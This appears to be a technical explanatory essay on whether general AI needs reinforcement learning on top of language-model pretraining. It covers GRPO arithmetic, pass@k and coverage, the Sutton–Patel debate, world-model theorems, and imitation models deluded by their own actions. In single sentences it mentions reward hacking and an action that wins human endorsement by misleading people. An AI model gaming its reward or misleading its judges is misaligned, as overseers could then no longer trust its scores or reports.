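# Whether general AI needs reinforcement learning as well as language model pretraining, and what a self-rewarding system would require

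## What pretraining and reinforcement learning do, and what is disputed

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from two kinds of training. In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), they train the network on its own attempts at tasks, so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. RL is the older idea. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by the leading RL researchers Silver and Sutton, lists backgammon, Go, Atari video games and the cooling of data centres among RL's earlier successes, none of which involved a language model.

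Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the pretraining of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, at 2.8 million GPU hours and the RL for the reasoning model R1 at 147,000, about 5% as much. The share of compute that developers spend on RL has grown quickly since then. Researchers disagree about whether general capability requires RL at all, and about whether RL could produce it without pretraining. A further question is where the scores would come from if people no longer supplied them.

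### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Pretraining compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

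Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. If a document reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 at that position, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that actually appears there.

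Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then rambled about Jeb Bush, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was built from the same base model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

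Two later stages use the same loss as pretraining but different data. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on narrower, better text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with good answers, and usually computes the loss only on the answers. Lambert suggests that about a million such pairs make a strong foundation for later training.

### Learning from reward

Lambert's simplest illustration of RL is a thermostat. Its state is the room temperature, its action is to switch the heater on or off, and its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings about. In each round of training, the thermostat acts, receives a reward, and updates its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

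The return is the total reward collected over an episode, often with later rewards given less weight. A value function is a learned prediction of the return from a given state. If the target is 70 degrees, for example, a room at 69 has a higher value than a room at 50. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted, and the training algorithm uses it to decide whether to make that action more or less likely.

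Text generation fits this frame. In the formulation that *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) adopts, the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, write the two objectives in matching notation:

| | Next-token prediction | Reinforcement learning |
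|---|---|---|
| Objective | $\max_\theta \sum_{x \in D} \sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ | $\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \sum_t r_t(x) \right]$ |
| Source of the sequences | a fixed collection of text, $D$ | the model's own attempts, drawn from its policy $\pi_\theta$ |
| Feedback | the right token at every position | a reward $r_t$, often a single number after the last token |

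*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the company behind R1, shows that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL can be written as the same equation. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that makes the tokens of some sequence more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, people chose the sequence and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the model produced the sequence and the coefficient depends on the reward. This coefficient can be negative, so RL can make bad answers less likely as well as good answers more likely.

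The distinction between pretraining and RL can blur further. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about ordinary text and rewarded it for predicting the next token correctly, which is RL on a pretraining corpus. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) interprets the usual pretraining loss as a form of policy optimisation that sets the starting policy for later RL. The most reliable differences between pretraining and RL are who wrote the sequences and what scored them.

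For language models, the score has mostly come from two sources. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 template for the method, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns 1 if the answer extracted from its response is 77 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a Fibonacci function earns 1 if its code passes the tests.

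Either kind of score can fail to measure what the designer wanted, so a model can earn a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. To limit it, developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

A self-rewarding system produces at least part of its own reward. A reward is internal if it depends only on the model's own judgements, its confidence or the agreement between its samples, and external if it depends on something the model does not control, such as the result of running a program, a proof checker, a measurement or a person.

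### One update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RL on language models that is simple enough to work through by hand. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a value function alongside the model, typically a second network of comparable size. GRPO drops the value function and instead estimates the model's expected reward by averaging the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt.

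Take one mathematics problem and eight attempts, two of them correct, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by $\sigma$:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

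This calculation divides by eight inside the square root, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Code that divides by seven gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones sum to zero.

The update then applies +1.73 to every token of the two correct attempts and −0.58 to every token of the six wrong ones. This is crude because every step in an attempt gets the same weight, so the update reinforces mistakes in correct attempts and penalizes sound reasoning in wrong ones. Useful steps get more reinforcement than mistakes only when averaged over many attempts. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update.

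A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65. When all eight rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and every advantage is then set to zero under a convention that *ExTra* (2026) describes as standard. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. For that reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

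### Counting attempts

How often a model succeeds in one try and whether it can succeed at all are different measurements, and much of the argument about RL turns on the difference. The standard tool is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 2% success rate on some problem has a pass@1 of 2%. At $k = 128$ the chance that every attempt fails is $0.98^{128}$, about 0.08, so pass@128 is about 92%. By the same formula, GRPO would have a successful attempt to learn from in about 15% of groups of eight attempts on that problem, and in about 73% of groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used.

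In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use pass@k at large $k$ to estimate which problems a model can solve. Coverage, a related notion, is how much probability a model gives to good answers before RL begins. Sharpening means making answers the model already favours more likely without adding new ones. If training raised a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, pass@1 would rise thirtyfold, but pass@128 would rise only from 92% to nearly 100%. Researchers dispute whether RL on language models does more than sharpen, and both sides use pass@k curves as their main evidence.

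Average pass@1 does not show how success rates vary across problems, and that variation affects pass@k. If half the problems in a test have a 4% success rate and the other half have a 0% success rate, pass@1 still averages 2%, but pass@128 is only about 50%. Yue and colleagues add that in mathematics a model may reach the right final number through bad reasoning, so they read samples of the worked solutions by hand. They also concede that at an astronomically large $k$ even random typing would produce a correct solution.

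### What "needs" could mean

Here, a generally capable system is one that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at a competent human level or better, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Han and colleagues use a similar standard, robust and adaptive reasoning across diverse domains. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now chairs the company AMI Labs, objects that human intelligence is itself specialised, since people can lose at chess to a cheap gadget. His objection counts against the word "general", but not against using the range of human work as a yardstick.

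The claim that such a system needs RL has a strong, a moderate and a weak form, and people often switch between them. In the strong form, RL is necessary in principle, because no amount of text and computing power would produce general capability through prediction alone. A single counterexample would refute this. In the moderate form, RL is necessary in practice, because prediction alone falls short with the data and hardware available now or soon. Silver and Sutton mostly argue for the moderate form when they write that high-quality human data is running out, though their point that undiscovered theorems cannot be in any existing text is closer to the strong form.

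The weak claim is that RL is merely more efficient than the alternatives. Anyone with a reliable checker can run the 2% model 128 times, keep whatever passes, and skip the training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models from scratch to say whether a string of 50 bits holds an odd or even number of ones, and found that adding GRPO to the same pretraining runs brought rapid gains that prediction alone did not match. RL only saves resources while the slower route remains feasible, but it becomes a practical necessity if the resources that route needs grow faster than anyone can supply them. The rate of growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap at one point.

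Two complications affect all three claims. First, developers also make reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of another model that went through RL, as Lambert describes. The resulting model has had no RL itself, but its training data would not exist without RL, so the question has to cover the models that produced the data too. Second, Silver and Sutton define RL broadly, as any learning to achieve a goal by trial and error, even when the parameters stay fixed and the system adapts only within a conversation. By that definition, a chatbot that fixes its code after an error message is doing RL, and it is hard to deny that general AI needs RL. The claim is more open to dispute if RL means only training on rewarded attempts.

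### Four positions

Silver and Sutton argue that experience should take over from human text, and they expect data from agents' own interactions to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". Sutton has also argued that acting well requires predicting consequences and rewards, and that imitating text does not teach this. Han and colleagues go further and propose replacing next-token pretraining with RL from scratch. They accept that this is infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, so they would start with synthetic tasks that use far fewer.

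Lambert holds that a leading system needs both pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). He says RL has become a "load-bearing component" of frontier training and that RLHF works only from a strong starting point.

On the third view, pretraining gives a model its capabilities and RL brings them out. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning paths of the RL-trained models they tested were already present in the base models, and that RL made them easier to sample. Lambert calls this idea the elicitation theory. He supports it with the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the later training. But he expects the theory to hold only where that later training is light.

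LeCun thinks AI should rely mainly on prediction and planning. Lambert recounts that in 2016 LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels is the bulk, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. LeCun wants AI to use a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the situation and an action. A planner can then use the model to search for actions that reach a goal. Brown University (2026) reports that he also regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, which is a separate claim from his view that little RL is necessary.

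His group's demonstration is V-JEPA 2, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The researchers pretrained it on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to plan their movements, and picked up and placed objects without task-specific training or reward. Silver and Sutton also want world models and planning, but their world models would predict reward too. The V-JEPA 2 robots worked towards a goal given as an image, so a person had already decided what counted as success.

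## The argument that acting well requires predicting consequences and rewards

V-JEPA 2 could plan the movements of robot arms because it predicted the result of each movement. Richard Sutton thinks that language models lack this kind of prediction, and that they are therefore the wrong starting point for reinforcement learning (RL). He argued this in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

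### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

The argument has three premises:

1. A language model learns to predict what a person would say in a situation. It does not learn to predict what would happen.
2. An action is right or wrong only relative to a goal. Next-token prediction is not a goal, because predicting the tokens does not change which tokens arrive.
3. Prior knowledge is an initial guess about what is true. If no action is right, a guess about the right action has nothing to be true of, so pretraining cannot supply prior knowledge for later learning.

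Sutton's preferred agent has four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that tracks the current situation, and a transition model (his term for a world model). The value function lets the agent learn from distant rewards before they arrive. If a chess program's value function raises its estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70% after a capture, that rise immediately reinforces the capture. Sutton applies the same idea, temporal-difference learning, to a startup whose payoff is ten years away. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is only a small, though crucial, part of what it predicts. Sutton therefore also wants most learning to be prediction, but he objects to predicting human words instead of the results of the agent's own actions.

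Patel replied that a language model does predict what happens next, since anyone can ask it how a user is likely to respond. Sutton answered that the model will not be surprised if the user responds differently, because nothing in it changes. Patel then pointed out that models do change course within a conversation, such as when they abandon an approach halfway through a mathematics problem. By this point the disagreement had shifted from prediction to whether learning has to change the model's parameters.

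Patel first proposed next-token prediction as a language model's goal, then conceded that it is not a goal about the external world. His better example was models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thought had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds. If he is right about that difference, it limits where the method works, but he has still accepted that developers can give a pretrained model a goal.

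That concession weakens the premise about prior knowledge. Once later training supplies a goal, some actions are right, and the habits a model learned from text can be a better or worse guess at them. Patel makes this point in his written reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), where he argues that the important question is whether a model of people helps a system start learning from ground truth. He thinks it plainly does, since nobody could have trained a model to Olympiad level by RL from scratch. He also suggests that imitation is just RL with episodes one token long. This is less convincing, because during pretraining the model's guess doesn't affect the text that follows, which was Sutton's complaint.

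Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that Arctic hunters have to copy their elders because no one person could work out every step of hunting and preparing a seal. Sutton agreed, but called such copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. He noted that nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes. If a general AI must do the range of intellectual work that humans do, inherited knowledge is a large part of what it needs, which favours Patel's view.

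Sutton's remaining argument against starting from a language model is that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to methods that scale better. He admits that his psychological explanation for this is speculation. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, and he put language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His main complaint there was that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using it. Javed, his former student and co-founder, had no objection to any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. He accepted the autocomplete model of the coding tool Cursor, which its developers update with batches of users' data, as an inefficient example of continual learning.

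### Whether text already trains prediction of consequences

A great deal of text records what happened after someone acted. A programming forum may contain a command followed by the error message it produced, and a transcript contains a question followed by the answer. Pretraining scores the model on all of these tokens. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows what follows when a sequence alternates between actions and observations. With $h$ for the history so far, $g$ for the task, $a$ for the next action and $o$ for the observation that follows it, the probability of the pair factorises as

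$$P(a, o \mid h, g) = \underbrace{P(a \mid h, g)}_{\text{policy}} \times \underbrace{P(o \mid a, h, g)}_{\text{consequence}}$$

Next-token prediction trains both factors. The model learns what a programmer would type from the tokens of the command, and how a computer responds from the tokens of the error message. Sutton's claim that language models learn only what people would say is too strong, because a computer produced the error message.

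Text is still an uneven record of consequences. People rarely write down the results of actions that nobody would think of taking, and Zhu warns that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. The people whose actions the text records also often knew things that the text leaves out, and more text would not fix this problem.

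### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model is trained on recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

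This model is a perfect predictor of the expert. When used to choose, it picks a box at random, because it has no information about where the prize is. It then predicts with certainty that it will get the prize, because the expert in its training data always chose the box with the prize, but the true chance is one half. The prediction is wrong because the expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model's random choice is not.

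The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, $P(\text{prize} \mid a)$ is the chance of a prize given that one observes the expert choosing $a$, and $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a))$ is the chance when something sets the action without knowing the hidden fact:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Feedback does not necessarily correct the error, as a second example from Ortega and colleagues makes clear. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert, without knowing which machine is best, starts by giving each a 20% chance. Suppose it happens to play machine 3. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, its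 estimate that machine 3 is the best becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.6$$

Now suppose the machine pays nothing, which ought to count against it. Bayes' rule gives the following estimates:

| Estimated chance that machine 3 is best | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
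| After it pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

After a failed attempt, the deluded model is more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start. Choosing machine 3 multiplies its odds against any one other machine by 6, and losing divides them by only 3, so each losing play doubles the odds. When Ortega and colleagues ran each rule three times for twenty rounds, the model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs. The model that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

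A language model's actions are the tokens it generates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper without knowing who wrote it. The guess then becomes part of the text the model continues from. People who name a paper's author in writing have usually looked it up, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

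Training a model to treat its actions as interventions is difficult with recordings alone. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the model acts, an expert says what they would have done in the same situation, and the loss is computed on the expert's answer. The expert must know the hidden fact and be available during training. A pretraining corpus contains only finished recordings, and Ortega and colleagues regard learning a reliable adaptive policy from those as an open problem. More recordings do not solve it, because each one still omits the fact that explained the action. The model's error is small, though, when the observations largely reveal the hidden fact, as a full error message often does for a programmer.

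Douglas and colleagues show that a model can lose the delusion without an expert by training on the results of its own attempts. They built a game with a padlock of 15 switches, in which part of the code changed from game to game. The recorded experts always knew the code. A small model trained on their games learned the fixed part, guessed the rest and wrongly predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, labelling the failures. Their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the success rate only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%, because training could not reveal the part of the code that changed at random. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

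The padlock result partly supports both Sutton and Patel. The model gained nearly all of its skill from imitation, and experience corrected its predictions. Correcting them required the model to act and observe the results, but not an algorithm that maximises reward.

### What competence at long tasks implies

Sutton claims that acting well requires a model of consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*, showing that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model.

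Their environment has finitely many states and actions, and an agent can get from any state to any other. When it takes a given action in a given state, each possible next state follows with a fixed probability $p$, called a transition probability. The agent always observes the current state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent receives the goal as an input and has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

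$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

This inequality is the regret bound. With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent has to succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best possible policy achieves 50% of the time.

The theorem states that an observer can then calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ of every transition probability $p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error that satisfies

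$$\left|\hat{p} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\; p\,(1-p)}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error in the transition's probability is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Depth can make up for poor performance, since the error is still at most 0.071 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate at depth 1,001.

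The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability, and the agent's goal is to win a bet about 20 pulls. Before pulling, it presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than $k$ times. An optimal agent bets on the more likely outcome, so its choice reveals which one that is. If the true probability is 0.7, it presses blue for every $k$ up to 13 and red from 14 onwards. Dividing the switching point by the number of pulls gives 14/20, or 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point, and the regret bound limits how far off it can be. Repeating the bets for other states and actions recovers the rest of the world model.

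Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve on the next step, but whose choices carry no information about the transition probabilities. Skill at such goals therefore does not imply a world model. Even for agents with longer goals, the guarantee is weak for rare events, because a small absolute error in an estimated probability can be many times larger than the probability itself.

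The competence requirement seems demanding because $\delta$ has to hold for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when agents don't meet it, using agents trained on recordings of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

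In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. The extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin on every bet already achieves half the best success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that goals offering only two alternatives are enough for the theorem when agents do not randomise.

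Cifuentes explains that the result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The agent also has no deadline, so after its first choice it can move at random and still perform optimally. Its only skill is judging which bet is more likely to succeed. A time penalty might make the theorem false, and if the goals referred only to observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

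Both theorems support Sutton's claim that acting well requires predicting consequences, but they leave open whether it requires reward. The environment has no reward function, and the proofs do not depend on how the agent was trained. Someone still has to specify goals, which is consistent with Sutton's point that an action is right only relative to a goal, but a goal supplied as an input is different from a reward used in training. A language model that handles long tasks in an environment well enough to meet the bound contains a model of that environment, whether it learned that model through pretraining, RL or both.

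The theorems also do not show that an agent plans with the model it contains. Some systems do learn a model and then plan with it, including V-JEPA 2 and the game-playing system MuZero, which, as Zhu describes, searches over dynamics it has learned. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that his field has no examples of this, but Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself.

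### Acting by prediction alone

If prediction can produce a world model, perhaps it can also produce good actions without RL. The Decision Transformer, a sequence model for control, is a direct attempt at this. Developers train it to predict the actions in recorded episodes, given each episode's return, rather than to maximise reward. To use it, they specify a high return, and the model produces the actions that its training data make likely given that return.

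This method confuses good decisions with good luck. Take a safe action that always pays 1 and a gamble that pays 10 in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe action. Suppose the data contain 1,000 episodes of each:

| Action | Episodes returning 10 | Episodes returning 1 | Episodes returning 0 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
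| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0.5 |

All 50 episodes with a return of 10 came from the gamble. Asked for a return of 10, the model therefore gambles every time:

$$P(\text{gamble} \mid R = 10) = \frac{50}{50 + 0} = 1$$

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a gambling environment of this kind to show that the failure persists even with infinite data. The prediction is correct, because anyone who got 10 did gamble, but it doesn't identify which action has the highest average reward.

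Asking for a return of 1 would select the safe action, but whoever sets the target has to know that 1 is the highest average return available. A value function estimates that average, so choosing the target still requires predicting reward.

Conditioning on success can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they start with diamonds, because they usually choose hearts later. As a result, only a third of the winners started with diamonds. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning starts with hearts two thirds of the time, as though its later choices would also be random, even though it would always complete the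 diamond sequence if it began one.

Training the model repeatedly on its own winning games fixes this. After the first conditioning, the model starts with diamonds in 1/3 of games. It wins all of those and half of the rest, so diamonds make up 1/2 of its winning starts. Further rounds raise the share to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy when the reward is either success or failure and the starting policy gives every action some probability. They also trained a small model on every possible game of noughts and crosses and conditioned it on winning. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent.

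In the gamble example, what the model learns depends on how training uses the results. Keeping only the episodes that returned 10 would train the model to gamble every time. Weighting each episode by its return would favour the safe action, whose share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, because twenty safe actions return 20 in total, while twenty gambles return 10 on average. But training a model on its own scored attempts is RL, even if each update uses the same loss as pretraining.

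Another proposal that avoids rewards is to use a predictor to identify the action people would judge best in hindsight, and then take that action. Richens and colleagues note that some AI safety proposals similarly rely on passive oracles, essentially world models, to avoid the dangers of building agents. Such proposals are attractive because a system trained only to answer correctly has no reward to exploit.

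Hindsight then has to be defined carefully. If people judge after seeing the outcome, they will prefer the safe action in 95% of cases, and a model that reports the most likely verdict will choose it. That is the right choice when the gamble pays 10. If the gamble paid 30, it would be worth 1.5 on average and would be the better choice, but the most likely verdict would still favour the safe action. People therefore have to judge which action was best given what one could know beforehand. To predict that judgement, the model has to estimate the possible consequences and how much people value each one, which amounts to predicting reward even if no one trains the model to maximise it.

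An action can also influence how people judge it. People might later endorse an action because it misled them, although supervised training gives a model no direct incentive to seek out such actions. The model could learn things its human teachers did not know by training on questions whose answers are later observed, such as next season's temperatures. But a record of events does not show what the model's own unfamiliar actions would cause. To correct its predictions about those actions, the model would have to act and train on the results, as the padlock model did.

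## Mathematical reasons why reinforcement learning needs a good starting model

The padlock model could learn from its own attempts because it had already learned to open some of the locks by imitation. Reinforcement learning (RL) has to find successes before it can make them more likely, so how much training it needs depends heavily on how often the starting model succeeds.

### When every attempt fails

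A GRPO group in which every attempt fails has only zero advantages, so it teaches the model nothing. Rare successes cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a prompt has one correct response, $y^*$, which the model produces with probability $\pi(y^*)$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that response increases $\log \pi(y^*)$. RL with a pass-or-fail reward increases the expected reward, which is $\pi(y^*)$ itself. The gradients, which give the direction and size of each update, are related by

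$$\nabla \pi(y^*) = \pi(y^*)\,\nabla \log \pi(y^*)$$

On average, RL pushes the model in the same direction as SFT, but the strength of the push is proportional to the model's chance of success. If that chance is one in a million, the push is a millionth as strong. GRPO makes the update larger after a rare success, but the model still has to produce that success first.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general bound that also covers graded rewards. For a prompt with expected reward $V$,

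$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across attempts. If every attempt earns 0.3 out of a possible 1, $\sigma$ is zero and the model stays at 0.3.

In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many prompts on which the small models GPT-2 and T5 earned poor rewards that barely varied. Raising the learning rate or adjusting the sampling temperature did not solve the problem, but a short round of SFT helped. On some datasets, RL after SFT on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all the prompts.

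### The odds of a first success

On long tasks, a modest difference between starting models becomes an enormous one. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get all of them right, and each succeeds independently with the same probability:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 20 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 8 |
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | about 1 million |

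On a task with 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% makes the search more than 800 times shorter. At 50%, if GRPO used groups of 64 attempts, only about one group in 16,000 would contain a success. Pretraining is well suited to raising the rate per step because it corrects the model at every token, even when the model couldn't have completed the whole task.

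A network with random parameters does far worse. If it picks tokens at random from the 40,000-token vocabulary that Han and colleagues consider, it needs about $40{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{46}$, tries to produce one specific string of 10 tokens. At a trillion tries a second, that would take more than $10^{26}$ years. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, but even if $10^{24}$ different strings were acceptable, the search would still take about $10^{22}$ tries.

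A model that carries out each step reliably can also fail to improve under RL because it never samples a complete solution. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports this result in small models. However, in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, RL led to general solutions on an odd-or-even task even though worked-out examples were rare in the pretraining data.

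### Coverage and prediction loss

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give coverage a precise definition. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of responses in the training data and $\hat\pi$ the pretrained model. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of responses drawn from the data that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the data distribution, so a lower value means better coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when one samples about $N$ responses and keeps the best.

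Prediction loss doesn't measure coverage well because it is an average, while coverage depends on the worst cases. For example, suppose two models are trained on data whose responses are always correct. Model A matches the data on 90% of prompts, but on the rest it gives the correct responses probabilities that are $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times too low. Model B gives them probabilities that are $e^2$ (about 7.4) times too low on every prompt.

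| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per response | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 |
| Prompts solved in one attempt | 90% | 14% |
| Prompts solved within 100 attempts | 90% | nearly 100% |

Model A has half the excess loss of model B and is much better on the first try. But RL would have almost nothing to learn from on the prompts that A fails, while with B it would have successes to reinforce on every prompt. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect in a small graph-reasoning experiment, where coverage sometimes got worse even as the loss kept falling.

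Low loss does imply some coverage. If $D$ is the excess loss over a whole response (its KL divergence from the data), then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\log(N/e)}$$

This guarantee is almost useless for long responses. An excess of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees failure on at most 10% of responses only with about $10^{44}$ attempts.

Pretraining does better than this bound suggests. For a model that fits its training data as well as possible, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of the form

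$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{A_n}{\log N} + B_{n,N}$$

Both terms depend on how flexible the family of models is and shrink as the number $n$ of training examples grows. Neither depends explicitly on the length of the response. Coverage can be good even when the loss is terrible. For example, if a response occurs once in 10,000 examples, a training set of 1,000 will probably not contain it, and the best-fitting model may give it a probability of zero. The excess loss is then infinite, but coverage fails for only 0.01% of responses.

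This theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data distribution exactly, and that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and later training. The data must also contain good responses to a later task to be useful for it. Training can fall short of the best fit, and Chen and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary gradient descent produces coverage failures that grow with response length. They also concede that nobody knows the minimal conditions for RL, since their proof of necessity covers only picking the best of several samples.

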